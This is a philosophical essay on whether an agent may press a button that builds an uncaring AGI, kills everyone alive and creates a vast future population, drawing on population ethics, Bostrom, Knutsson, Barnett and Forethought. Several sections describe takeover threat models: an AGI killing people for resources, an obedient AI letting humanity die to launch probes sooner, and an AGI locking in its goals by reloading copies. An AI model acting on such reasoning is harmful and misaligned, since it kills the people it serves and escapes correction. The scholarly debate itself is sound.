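# May an ethical agent press a button that builds AGI, kills everyone alive and brings about a vast future population?

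## The case and the question it asks

In this case, an agent can press a button that builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer system with at least human-level intelligence in a wide range of areas. The AGI is built without any care for the people who share the planet with it. If the agent presses the button, everyone now alive dies, and a vast population comes to exist that would not have existed otherwise. The question of whether an ethical agent may press it belongs partly to the ethics of killing and partly to population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people live.

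### The terms of the case

The agent is an individual who acts alone and without anyone's authorization. The agent has no grudge and seeks no private gain. A human agent dies with everyone else. In *The World Destruction Argument*, Knutsson (2017) also limits his study of similar cases to individuals, because he thinks the inquiry would look quite different for a state or a world government.

The people who die are the present people, meaning everyone alive when the agent chooses, about eight billion. None of them has agreed to this. They die quickly and without pain, so any objection to pressing has to rest on the deaths themselves. The case does not specify how the AGI kills them. Knutsson mentions several ways such a system might kill everyone: it might use up the resources people need, turn their bodies into raw material, or remove them because they could interfere with its plans. For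 some theories of killing, it matters a good deal whether the deaths are a by-product or a means.

Those who gain are future people, meaning people not yet alive, whose existence may depend on the choice. "People" here includes sentient machines as well as biological beings. They are assumed to be conscious and to have lives that are good for them, though many would dispute the first assumption. Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, reports the common worry that an AI civilization would contain no consciousness and so nothing of moral value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has likened such a civilization to "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks the worry is confused. Readers who share it can imagine successors who are beyond doubt conscious, since otherwise there is nothing to weigh against the deaths.

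Barnett cites Bostrom's estimate that settled space could support far more than 10²³ human lives. If the new population were 10²³, there would be about 12.5 trillion future people for every person alive today.

Barnett calls human extinction caused by AI a "catastrophe of replacement", because the machines that destroyed humanity would probably go on to build their own civilization where a human one might have been. An asteroid could kill the same eight billion people and leave no successors. The case as stated leaves out the many descendants humanity might have had if left alone, whom the button would prevent from ever living. Whether they count against pressing depends on the baseline, which is what happens if the agent does not press.

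### Certain death and a gamble

The case has two versions. In the certain case, pressing the button is sure to kill everyone alive and produce the vast future, and the agent knows this. No real agent could know this, but the stipulation is useful: it rules out refusing merely because the plan might fail.

In the risky case, pressing may kill all present people or may greatly benefit them. Barnett argues that the second possibility should be taken as seriously as the first, because a system capable of killing everyone would also be capable of curing ageing or creating great material abundance. If the chance that everyone dies is 10 percent, the expected number of deaths is 10 percent of 8 billion, or 800 million, although either everyone or no one would actually die.

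The certain and risky cases differ in who could benefit as well as in the odds. In the certain case, everyone alive dies and all the benefits go to people who don't yet exist. In the risky case, the eight billion people in danger would also benefit if things went well, so an agent could at least try to defend pressing the button as a gamble taken for their sake, a defence that fails in the certain case. Arguments about how fast to develop AI are mostly about the risky case, and a person can favour speed there, as Barnett does for the sake of people alive today, without being committed to any view about the certain case.

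### Better, permitted and required

Knowing whether the world with the vast population is better than the world without it does not yet tell the agent what to do. Comparisons of this kind belong to population axiology. Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, describes the field as the study of when one state of affairs is better than another, where the two may differ in how many people ever live and in who those people are.

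The standard illustration is a surgeon with five patients who will die without new organs, and one healthy visitor whose organs would save them all. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, reports that everyone she asked said the surgeon may not cut the visitor up. In her harder version, the surgeon himself poisoned the five, so he will have killed five people if he does nothing but only one if he operates. Thomson holds that he still must not operate, even though killing five is worse than killing one. She concludes that judgements about which acts are worse "do not by themselves settle the question what it is permissible" to do.

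An agent facing the button may likewise judge an outcome better and still refuse to bring it about. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes a machine that might well believe that, for any human population, some population of "super-beneficiaries" would be more valuable, but would not act on that belief because its duties forbid it. The belief and the refusal are consistent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a milder version of this position in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. They endorse the idea of one day building minds that surpass humanity, but reject killing everyone to get there.

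Whether an agent may do something is a separate question from whether the agent must do it. In a case that Thomson takes from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a trolley with failed brakes is heading for five workmen, and the driver can steer it onto a side track where it will kill one. Everyone Thomson asked agreed that the driver may turn the trolley, but only some said that he must. This section's question is whether the agent may press the button. If the answer is no, the agent must leave the button alone, but a yes would leave open whether walking away is wrong.

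Five ideas come up at every later stage.

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. In its usual form, it requires an agent to do whatever has the best result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) points out that this seems to make every act either required or forbidden, leaving none merely permitted.

The total view says that one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of well-being, regardless of who has it. The view does not by itself require any action. Combined with consequentialism, it gives the traditional form of utilitarianism, but a person can accept either view without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims and notes that most pairs of them are logically independent.

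On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only because it is better or worse for people who exist or will exist anyway. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, states that on this view we have no reason to add happy lives to the world for its own sake. In the case where the outcome is certain, the 10²³ future people live only if the agent presses, so the view does not count their happiness as a reason to press.

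A constraint is a moral ban on a kind of act, such as killing, that holds even when the act would have the better result. Theories that contain constraints are called deontological. In the most familiar of them, an agent may not kill one innocent person even to stop others from killing several innocent people. Threshold deontologists, by contrast, hold that an agent may break a constraint once enough is at stake.

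To do harm is to bring it about, and to allow harm is to fail to prevent it. Someone who holds a baby's head under water kills the baby, while someone who sees a baby lying face down in a puddle and walks on lets it die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists believe that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all their opponents disagree.

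### Related cases

Philosophers have imagined the killing of everyone before, usually to embarrass a theory. R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, aimed at Karl Popper's proposal that ethics should seek the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would suffer at least a little before dying a natural death, so the weapon is bound to reduce suffering, and on Popper's principle the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart thought that we should "assuredly regard such an action as wicked". (The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had published the same kind of argument three years earlier, Knutsson notes, as an objection to his own theory.)

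Smart's ruler kills to end suffering and leaves nobody to come afterwards, whereas the agent who presses the button kills to make room for future happiness. Smart remarked that an ordinary utilitarian can condemn the ruler because the killing prevents all the enjoyment that the victims' lives would have contained. The agent is harder for the same utilitarian to condemn, because the happiness of the future people may exceed that loss many times over.

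Jamieson (1984), in *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing*, described a replacement case that is closer to the button case. Someone painlessly kills everyone now alive and replaces them with equally happy people. The two cases differ in size, which affects whether the agent merely may press the button or must. Knutsson says that, for the traditional utilitarian, an act is right if its sum of well-being is at least as great as that of any other available act. If killing and not killing produce equal sums, both are right. If pressing the button produces a larger sum, only pressing is right, so a traditional utilitarian has to say that the agent must press it.

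Knutsson also discusses an agent who uses an AGI to kill and replace everybody. There he considers how likely it is that such an act would ever have the best results in real life, which the case with a certain outcome assumes.

In a variant from 2019, the people who disappear choose to do so. In *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, Richard Ngo (2019) asked readers of an online forum whether they accepted what utilitarianism seems to imply about such cases. Carl Shulman, a researcher who is sympathetic to consequentialism but does not call himself a utilitarian, answered that he rejected these implications, mainly on contractarian grounds, which appeal to terms on which people with different values could agree to live together. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written on decision theory, then proposed a case meant to avoid that objection. In it, almost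 all humans have become utilitarians and colonized the universe, and someone invents a way to replace them with beings of greater well-being.

Dai first wrote that the humans who are utilitarians should then commit mass suicide. After an exchange with Ngo, he changed this to say that utilitarianism endorses humans "voluntarily replacing themselves". He wanted a case that avoided both the contractarian objection and doubt about which moral theory is correct. Ngo thought the new wording dealt with most of the contractarian objection, but that no clean wording would deal with the doubt about moral theories. Another participant, Michael St Jules, found the result much less repugnant than the original cases, since the people in it act on their own belief and need not harm anyone else.

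That reaction is some evidence, though from only one reader, that much of the horror at the button comes from what the agent does to people who never agreed to it. Someone who doesn't object to Dai's volunteers but is horrified by the button is objecting to the killing, and may still value the successors just as much. If both cases horrify them, they have some other objection, perhaps to the idea that new lives can make up for old ones at all.

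### The order of the judgement

A judgement on the button has to start with what would happen if no one pressed it, including how the present people would fare and who would come after them. Without that baseline, we cannot say whether pressing the button would be better or would do harm, because both are comparisons. The next question is whether the well-being of people who would otherwise never have lived can outweigh the deaths of people who are already alive. Someone who decides that it cannot has no reason left to press the button when the outcome is certain, and can end the inquiry there.

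Someone who decides that it can must then ask whether pressing the button kills people or merely lets them die. Killing falls under the strictest constraint that most deontologists recognize, whereas a good enough result might justify letting people die. If the constraint applies, there is still the question of how strong it is. The button tests that about as hard as any case could, with eight billion victims and 10²³ beneficiaries.

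Risk comes after these steps because each must be reconsidered when the outcome is uncertain. People alive today may gain if the agent presses the button, and the agent no longer knows that pressing it will kill anyone. Doubt about theory comes last because an agent who has worked through every earlier step may still be unsure whether the total view is correct or whether constraints exist, and has to decide about the button anyway.

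## What happens if the button is left alone

Pressing the button leaves eight billion people dead and a vast population of successors alive. How much this adds depends on what would have happened otherwise. If humanity was about to die out and leave nobody behind, pressing the button adds that whole population. If humanity was going to fill the galaxies itself a little later, pressing adds very little and may leave the universe with fewer good lives.

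### Three baselines

To compare baselines, we need to estimate how many people would live in the button's future. In *Astronomical Waste*, a paper on what humanity loses by settling space slowly, Bostrom (2003) supposes that an average star could sustain about ten billion biological humans. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars, so it could hold 10²³ people at once. If each lives for a century and their civilization lasts a billion years, that makes 10³⁰ lives in all. The calculations below use this figure.

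If the button is left alone, the people alive today might live out their lives and have no successors. Bostrom assumes that a sudden extinction would take about 40 years from the average person alive, which comes to 320 billion years of life for eight billion people. The successors created by pressing the button would have 10³² years between them. The total view therefore clearly favours pressing it, while a person-affecting view clearly opposes it. If an asteroid were instead going to kill everyone tomorrow, pressing the button would take only a day from each person, and even someone who gives no weight to new lives could object to little except the killing itself.

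Other civilizations might arise if humans died out, so assuming an empty future is much stronger than assuming one without humans. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the chance that another species would rebuild civilization at better than even if most other mammals survived. Even if life on Earth never produced higher intelligence again, the essay gives a chance of around 50 percent that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. If both chances are treated as 50 percent, the region has a one in four chance of staying empty. Pressing the button to prevent an empty universe would then add perhaps a quarter of the value it seemed to, if those other civilizations would be about as good as the successors'. These figures are guesses, and a species that took 300 million years to appear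 would miss almost a third of a billion-year future.

Suppose humanity has a long future but never builds AGI. How that future compares with the button's depends largely on whether people leave the solar system. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, wonderfully happy, free to live almost as they like, and at peace. Over a billion years that makes 10¹⁸ lives, a trillion times fewer than in the button's future. On the total view, even this world is worth almost nothing compared with the button's. If these humans instead settled the supercluster by slow, ordinary means, taking 100,000 years longer than an AGI would, they would lose only one ten-thousandth of the billion years.

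The third possibility is that people build AGI later and with care. Suppose they take 50 years to make sure it will benefit them, and it then fills space just as the button's AGI would have. Pressing the button gains a head start of 50 years, or 5 × 10²² lives. Present people also lose more than under the other baselines, since some of them might have lived to enjoy what a carefully built AGI brings. In 2003 Bostrom already thought it unwarranted to give less than about a 1 percent chance that the necessary breakthroughs would come within current lifetimes.

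The table compares these baselines with the certain case. The last column shows how good the successors' lives must be, relative to the lives they displace, for pressing the button to be better on the total view.

| If the agent does not press | Future lives without the button | Quality the successors' lives need |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows the present people | 0 | Barely worth living |
| 100 billion happy humans at a time, no AGI | 10¹⁸ | One trillionth as good |
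| Careful AGI after 50 years, 90% likely to succeed | 9 × 10²⁹ on average | 90% as good |
| Careful AGI after 50 years, sure to succeed | 10³⁰ minus 5 × 10²² | 99.999995% as good |

So the total view's verdict on the certain case depends on what would happen if nobody pressed the button. If the future would otherwise be empty, almost any successors would justify pressing. If the alternative is a careful AGI that is sure to work, the successors' lives must be practically as good as the ones humanity would have created, and a shortfall of one percent makes pressing a mistake. With no shortfall, though, pressing still produces more than six trillion extra lives for each person killed, even compared with the careful AGI.

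Some people will object to the trillionth in the second row, because they may think that common-sense utopia already has a good share of all the value a future could have, so that multiplying its population by a trillion would improve it only modestly. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) reports a similar intuition, that a guaranteed common-sense utopia isn't worth giving up for a 99.9 percent risk of painless extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of a better future, however good. One way to capture this intuition is to say that value rises with total well-being but flattens out towards a ceiling. An agent with that view has much less reason to press the button if the alternative is a happy human future.

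The ceiling gives less protection than it seems to. If it applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe already holds enormous populations elsewhere, anything that happens here changes the total only slightly. The curve is nearly straight over such a small change, so the agent would compare the two futures much as the total view does. The ceiling also makes the best choice today depend on how well aliens and ancient societies have fared, which Forethought finds absurd.

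### Delay against risk

*Astronomical Waste* is best known for its estimates of how many potential lives are lost through even a tiny delay. Besides the estimate for biological humans, Bostrom made one for digital people, whose minds would run on computers. He assumed that advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computer operations a second from a star, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ digital lives a century. Each second of delay in settling it means the loss of about 10²⁹ potential digital lives, or over 10¹³ biological ones.

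At the lower figure of 10¹³ lives a second, a delay of 0.8 milliseconds loses as many potential lives as there are people on Earth, about eight billion. Writers often quote a biological figure of 10¹⁴ a second, which shortens the delay to 80 microseconds. With digital lives it shrinks to 8 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds. If a careful route and a reckless route to the same future were equally likely to succeed, the total view would not justify waiting even one second to spare everyone alive.

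Bostrom nevertheless concluded that a utilitarian should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone could realistically cause last for years or decades, so a civilization loses far less of its future by starting late than by never starting. He calculated that reducing the risk of losing that whole future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. A number of that size follows from how long galaxies last, since one percent of a billion years is 10 million years.

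Suppose, then, that the careful route succeeds with 90 percent probability after 50 years, and the reckless one with 50 percent probability now. Let the future last a billion years and lose value in proportion to any delay. Waiting costs 50 divided by a billion, or 5 parts in 100 million. The expected value of the careful route, as a share of the full future, is

0.9 × (1 − 0.00000005) = 0.899999955

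and that of the reckless route is 0.5. The careful route would still be ahead after a delay of 444 million years. Or keep the delay at 50 years and ask how much safer the careful route has to be. An improvement of one in 40 million in the chance of success is enough.

The loss from delay may be smaller still. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve and measures the value of the whole future by the area under it. Delay shifts the curve to the right. If the end comes on a fixed date, as when the last usable stars burn out, part of the curve moves past the end and that area is lost. If the end moves too, because a civilization tends to ruin itself a certain number of years after it begins, the area stays the same and nothing is lost by waiting. Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, argues that we know very little about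 which of these is true, and that this undermines the case for reaching the future sooner. Bostrom's picture of suns shining on empty rooms suggests a fixed end, but uncertainty about this can only strengthen the case for the careful route.

None of this protects anyone if the button is certain to work. A careful route with a 90 percent chance of success then produces 10²⁹ fewer lives on average than the button. Bostrom's reasoning favours whatever gives the vast future its best chance, which is usually caution but here is pressing the button. The earlier calculation favoured sparing the people alive today because the reckless route was likely to fail. Their own lives barely affected the result, since eight billion is about one part in 50 billion billion of the careful route's margin.

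### An AI that follows its instructions

The sums above assumed that a careful AGI would leave people alive, but making an AI do what its builders ask does not ensure this. Suppose engineers build an AI that does exactly what they ask, and they ask it to create as much value as possible with the energy of the accessible universe. The AI has to launch its first probes using matter and energy from near Earth, and people need some of that to stay alive. Every second it saves by taking their share is worth another 10²⁹ lives. By the standard the engineers gave it, the AI should probably take everything and let the people die.

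This dilemma of astronomical sacrifice is uncomfortable because nobody was reckless and nothing malfunctioned. Asking people for their consent would not help much. An AI could offer to copy them into computers before using up their planet, but in the time it took to ask one person, more potential lives would be lost than there have ever been humans.

One objection is that if the present must always be sacrificed for a larger future, that future must in turn be sacrificed for a still larger one, and nobody ever enjoys anything. The reply is that the accessible universe is finite and its energy runs down, so the sacrifices must eventually end. They might also come at long intervals, with plenty of good life in between. This seems right, but it shows only that the policy eventually benefits someone, and the people living on Earth when the AI arrives still gain nothing from it.

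The easier solution is to change the instructions. An AI told to protect the people alive would do so, and leaving them a small share of the universe would barely reduce the total. But the example does affect the baseline. If the careful AGI of 50 years from now would use up everyone's resources, then pressing the button takes at most 50 years from each person alive today, and on a person-affecting view the case looks much more like the one in which nobody comes after them. A "careful" AGI therefore has to be more than obedient if it is to give present people a future that the button would take away.

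### Would the successors' future be worth having?

The case where the outcome is certain assumes that the new population has good lives. Anyone who applies it to real AI has to ask whether a carelessly built AGI would produce such a population.

Barnett also draws on his idea of a catastrophe of replacement to argue that Bostrom's preference for safety doesn't carry over to AI. If machines settle the cosmos in our place, the 10²³ lives are not at stake, and the loss is the eight billion people who die, which he calls an absolute disaster for them. He therefore weighs the risk against what faster progress could do for people alive today, including those who would otherwise die waiting for new medicine. Delaying AI by a year to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points seems clearly worthwhile to him, but delaying it by a decade to cut the risk by one point does not. Bostrom would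 have accepted a delay a million times as long for that one-point reduction.

This rests on an argument from impartiality. Someone who counts well-being equally wherever it occurs cannot prefer a human future just because it is human. Every generation already dies and leaves the world to people who do not share all its values, and few of us call that a catastrophe. A total utilitarian who fears replacement by machines needs a reason to expect the machines' lives to go worse, and attachment to the human species is not such a reason.

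But Bostrom's definition of an existential risk covers both the end of Earth-originating intelligent life and anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An AI civilization avoids the first but might well be an example of the second. Forethought imagines a superintelligent AI that takes over and creates a future of almost no value, while keeping some humans around as humans keep giant pandas. This would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. Whether replacement is an astronomical loss therefore depends on how good the AI civilization would be. As Forethought points out, believing that some civilization is better than none does not settle this. Anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be bad in the long run must also judge that the AI civilization would be worse than the human one.

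The choice between the two civilizations matters unless they are extraordinarily close in value. In the discussion under Barnett's post, David Denkenberger said their values would have to differ by less than one part in a billion, and thought the true margin was far smaller. If 10³⁰ future lives are weighed against eight billion present people, the margin is about one part in 10²⁰. Barnett replied that this treats the choice as one between a universe run by humans forever and a universe run by AIs forever. In his view, humans will probably lose control eventually, so preventing a takeover now only buys a very brief time by astronomical standards. Denkenberger answered that preventing a takeover can still matter even if humans will probably lose control later. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that they do, and that an AI future is 10 percent less valuable than a human one. Preventing the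 takeover is still worth one percent of ten percent of 10³⁰ lives, or 10²⁷.

Denkenberger's arithmetic is more convincing, but it assumes that we can tell which future is better and that the difference will last. Barnett doubts that anyone can predict effects over billions of years. Forethought gives a reason to think such effects could last. A dominant power could have an AGI enforce a constitution, keep copies of the AGI in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. This arrangement might hold indefinitely. If it did, the values of whoever controls the first AGI would matter enormously, and a carelessly built AGI could lock in its own goals the same way.

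If Barnett is right that we either can't influence the far future or can't foresee it, the main consideration is the eight billion people alive today. In the version of the case where the button is certain to work as described, pressing it kills all of them.

Barnett rejects the worry that the successors would lack consciousness because he thinks it gives biological matter an unjustified special power to produce moral value. He adds that even if machines did lack consciousness, someone arguing for delay would have to show that it durably prevents a world run by them rather than postponing it. This second argument works against people who want to slow AI down a little, but it is weaker against someone deciding whether to press the button. If the machines lack consciousness, pressing it guarantees a world without conscious beings, while leaving it alone keeps open the chance that people find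 out what makes a mind conscious before they hand anything over to machines.

Consciousness might also come in forms that make the question of replacement hard to state. Dylan Richardson, another reader of Barnett's post, thought AI minds might exist only in brief episodes that end with each task, as bursts of agony that stop only when a human approves, or as a single enormous mind. He put the chance of the merely episodic kind at 50 percent, but this was a random guess. The possibility of agony matters because it would make the new population worse than none, and the largest sums in this section would then count against pressing the button. Toby Tremlett raised the possibility that people might die before AI can look after itself, for instance from an engineered disease. The power plants would then fail and the machines would stop too.

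### How hard a good future is to reach

Even if the successors are conscious and do not suffer, their future could be worth very little compared with what the same resources might have produced. Forethought assigns a value of 0 to extinction with no worthwhile successor, and 1 to the best future that humanity could realistically achieve. A future worth 0.5 is as good as an even gamble between those two. Most futures that sound wonderful may score low on this scale, because a single mistake can lose most of the value. A civilization might create the wrong kind of minds, misunderstand what makes a life go well, or use only a small part of the space available. If value grows in line with resources, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

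A toy model shows how a future that does fairly well on everything can still fall far short of its potential value. In the model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so with five factors the average value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Even a future at the 75th percentile reaches only 0.034.

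The value we should expect from a carelessly built AGI depends on which goals it is likely to have, so it need not be near zero just because most possible goals are worthless. Forethought warns against this kind of inference by pointing out that almost all possible ways of arranging matter fail to produce a working car, yet it does not follow that General Motors will probably fail to produce one. Engineers train AI systems on human writing and select them for being useful to people, so their goals will not be a random draw from all possible goals. But in the button case, nobody has checked what the AGI's goals are.

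Humans could also miss the narrow target of a near-best future. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) puts the chance that humanity survives this century without a near-total loss of value at more than 80 percent, but expects the future after that to be less than 10 percent as good as it could be. If we treat those bounds as point estimates, leaving the button alone yields an expected 8 percent of the value of the best feasible future (0.8 × 0.1). On the total view, an AGI civilization that was certain to arise and achieved 9 percent would be better. MacAskill also allows that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if those systems arrived at the right moral view and cared about acting on it. A future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be bleak, since its joy and freedom would be entirely real, as a contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with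 Fin Moorhouse* pointed out.

The two routes may differ in whether anyone is trying to bring about a good future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because people set out to build them. Humans who spent 50 years on a careful AGI could use some of that time to work out what a good future would be and aim for it, although they might easily fail or not bother. An AGI built without care might come to aim at the same thing, but only by luck. If that luck is worth 3 percent of the best feasible future and the human effort is worth 8 percent, which is MacAskill's figure, then pressing the button kills everyone alive and more than halves the value of what comes after them.

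## Whether new lives can make up for the deaths of existing people

The case for pressing the button has so far depended on counting every happy successor as a gain. Anyone who rejects that assumption can ignore the 10³⁰ new lives and consider only the eight billion deaths. Even if the assumption is right, defenders of pressing must still show that the gain can justify killing, because a reason to create happy people might support having children but not killing anyone to bring them into existence.

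### Is a happy life a reason to create it?

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy ...". *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry* (Adelstein 2024) quotes this line in order to attack it. The slogan rests on the idea that whatever is good must be good for someone. If a couple decide not to have a child, no child is worse off, because there is no such child. *Life Extension versus Replacement* (Arrhenius 2008) quotes the philosopher John Broome's reasoning on this point. If living were better for a woman than never having lived, then never having lived would have been worse for her, but she would not have existed for it to be worse for her. So no one in the future population loses anything if the agent doesn't press the button, whereas eight billion people lose the rest of their lives if the agent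 does.

The same logic would also permit creating miserable lives. *It's Good To Create Happy People*, an essay against person-affecting views, imagines a machine that creates babies over a furnace. None of the babies would otherwise have existed, so none is worse off than it would have been, but the machine is obviously bad. Defenders of Narveson's slogan therefore usually hold that the misery in a new life is a reason not to create it, but the happiness in a new life is not a reason to create it. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry, and Frick's (2014) doctoral dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, defends it.

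On its own, the asymmetry seems to imply that nearly all parenthood is wrong. Any large group of births includes some miserable lives, which count against having the children, while the happiness of the rest doesn't count in favour. If one successor in a million were miserable, the button's future would contain 10²⁴ miserable people, and the happiness of the others would not offset their misery. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer avoids this implication by separating reasons that require an act from reasons that merely permit it. The suffering in a new life gives us a requiring reason not to create it, while the happiness gives us only a permitting reason, which can make it acceptable to have a child whose life will contain some pain. On this view, the successors' happiness might help make pressing the button permissible but could never make it obligatory. Pummer used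 to think otherwise, writing in 2016 that it would be wrong not to push a button that required no sacrifice and created billions of happy people on Eden-like planets.

The slogan also faces a problem if "neutral" means "equally good". Creating Bob at well-being level 10 and creating him at level 100 would each be exactly as good as creating no one, and therefore as good as each other, yet level 100 is plainly better. Defenders of the slogan generally respond that a world with an extra happy person is incomparable with the world without that person, meaning that it is neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. Similarly, someone torn between law and medicine may think neither career is better, and a slightly higher salary in law would not settle the choice.

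### The two buttons

Adelstein argues that we have a reason to create happy people, using an example with two buttons. The first creates a happy person who will live for 70 years and gives a 70-year-old stranger one more year of life. Pressing it seems right, since both people benefit and nobody loses. A second button then becomes available, which cancels the stranger's extra year before he has received any of it and lengthens the new person's life from 70 years to 90. The new person is by now certain to exist, so the agent is choosing between one year for a stranger and twenty years for someone else, and pressing seems right again. Together, the two presses leave the stranger where he started and create a happy person who lives to 90. If each press was worth making, a single button that does only this should also be worth pressing.

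Someone who believes in incomparability can object that one year for a stranger is too small a benefit to make the first button worth pressing. Adelstein answers that some benefit must be large enough. If creating a happy person also gave somebody more well-being every second than all of history has contained, it would surely be worth doing. The second button then only has to offer the new person a much larger benefit than that. This argument could fail if there were a limit to how well a life can go. Suppose the limit is 100,000 units of well-being, creating someone is justified only if it gives existing people 50,000 units, and redirecting the benefit is right only if it becomes four times as large. The new person would then need 200,000 units, which is above the limit. Adelstein doubts that many people will want to defend the asymmetry with such assumptions.

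A better reply is to deny the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that how two options compare cannot depend on whether a third is available. A diner violates it if he chooses apple pie over blueberry, then switches to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry. Adelstein's argument needs the principle because it compares outcomes two at a time and then combines the results.

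A person-affecting view can rank the outcomes separately for each choice the agent might face. If the agent can only press the first button or do nothing, pressing is better, because the stranger gains. If the agent has already pressed it, pressing the second is better, because the new person will now exist anyway and has more to gain than the stranger. If the only choice is between doing nothing and creating someone who lives to 90, neither is better. Each ranking is internally consistent, and the view does not require them to agree. An agent who faces both buttons can foresee that pressing the first will lead to pressing the second. The real choice is then between doing nothing and creating a person who lives to 90, so there is no reason to press the first button.

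Adelstein finds this absurd. He imagines someone about to press a button that creates a baby and also benefits a stranger. A friend offers to give the baby 20 million times that benefit instead. The would-be parent replies that anyone with a baby ought to take the offer, and that having a baby is therefore no longer worthwhile. An agent who reasons like this might also prefer a button that brings 8 units of benefit to one that brings 10, merely because the better button leads to a further choice.

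These are real drawbacks, but someone who holds the person-affecting view can explain them in a way the diner cannot. On this view, how much the new person's interests matter depends on whether she will exist whatever the agent does, and pressing the first button changes that. The two-button argument shows that denying that a life's happiness is a reason to create it has serious drawbacks, but not that the denial is incoherent.

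Those who accept that creating a happy person is good will find it hard to hold that the reason to do so is weak. On their view, giving an existing person 50 units of happiness and also creating someone at level 1 is better than only giving the 50 units. If the agent can instead give the new person those 50 units plus one more, bringing her to level 52, the result is better still. So creating someone at level 52 is better than giving an existing person 50 units, and new happiness counts for about as much as benefits to existing people.

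But nobody in these examples loses something they already have. The stranger misses out on an extra year he had not begun to live. The AGI button would take the rest of their lives from eight billion people, and a person can press both of Adelstein's buttons without believing that new happiness could make up for that loss.

### Killing and replacing

In Jamieson's replacement argument, someone painlessly kills everyone and replaces them with equally happy people. On the total view, a painless death is bad because of the well-being it prevents. If a woman's remaining years would have contained 40 units of well-being, then on this view a new life with 40 units fully makes up for her death. Jamieson wrote that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism partly because it seemed open to this argument.

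In Knutsson's Suboptimal Earth case, someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on the planet, and replace them with genetically modified creatures, brains in vats or sentient machines, which would make the future sum of well-being greater, possibly by only a little. In his Suboptimal Paradise case, the world is already a paradise without any suffering, and someone can kill everyone in it and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing is right in both cases.

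In the first case, a utilitarian might defend the killing by saying that our lives are not very good and that it at least spares us future pain, but this defence doesn't apply to people in paradise. The AGI button resembles Suboptimal Earth, except that the gain is enormous rather than slight. Utilitarianism would approve of the killing even for one extra unit of well-being, though a utilitarian may find it easier to accept when the gain is so large.

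Philosophers have long used cases like Smart's ruler to reject negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimize suffering. In the version of his paper published in 2019, Knutsson argues that killing everyone is at least as much of a problem for traditional utilitarianism, so the objection is no reason to prefer the traditional theory. He thinks the traditional theory has the bigger problem, because killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet ends an injured animal's pain or a police officer shoots someone who is about to murder a bystander. Producing extra happiness in new beings does not seem to him enough to justify killing anyone.

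Knutsson thinks this for an unusual reason, which is that he believes positive well-being does not exist. When he looks back on his major accomplishments, he finds relief and some excitement about the future, but nothing he would place above neutral. Someone who agrees with him has no happiness to weigh against the deaths and can reject the button at once. Most people think that some experiences are good in themselves. For them, his comparison between killing to prevent evils and killing to create goods is an intuition that large enough goods might still outweigh.

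If the successors suffer even slightly, a vast population of them will suffer far more in total than eight billion people could in the rest of their lives. In that case, negative utilitarianism forbids pressing the button, even though it is notorious for implying that we should end the world, and traditional utilitarianism requires pressing it.

### Successors without a massacre

Some philosophers welcome the idea of replacing humans with beings who live better, but do not recommend killing anyone. Knutsson translates a passage in which the utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö imagines a starry sky where every point of light is a blissful robot, and asks why we would not step down in favour of beings who live so much better than we do. Knutsson thinks Tännsjö may have been imagining a gradual and peaceful transition.

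Shiller makes the full argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant trait we choose, including consciousness, and without the ageing, cruelty and unfulfillable desires that evolution left in us. He argues that our limited land, energy and effort would support better lives if they went to such minds instead of human beings. He then appeals to the principle that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if we can do so with a comparatively small sacrifice, even if this changes which individuals will exist.

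Shiller defends the principle by comparing it with the common view that it is wrong to heat the planet for our own profit, even though many of the people who will suffer from the heat will exist only because of our decision. He sees no good reason why the well-being of people whose identity we determine should count when we might make the future worse but not when we might make it better. He concludes that, once we can build such creatures, we should engineer human extinction and leave them the resources.

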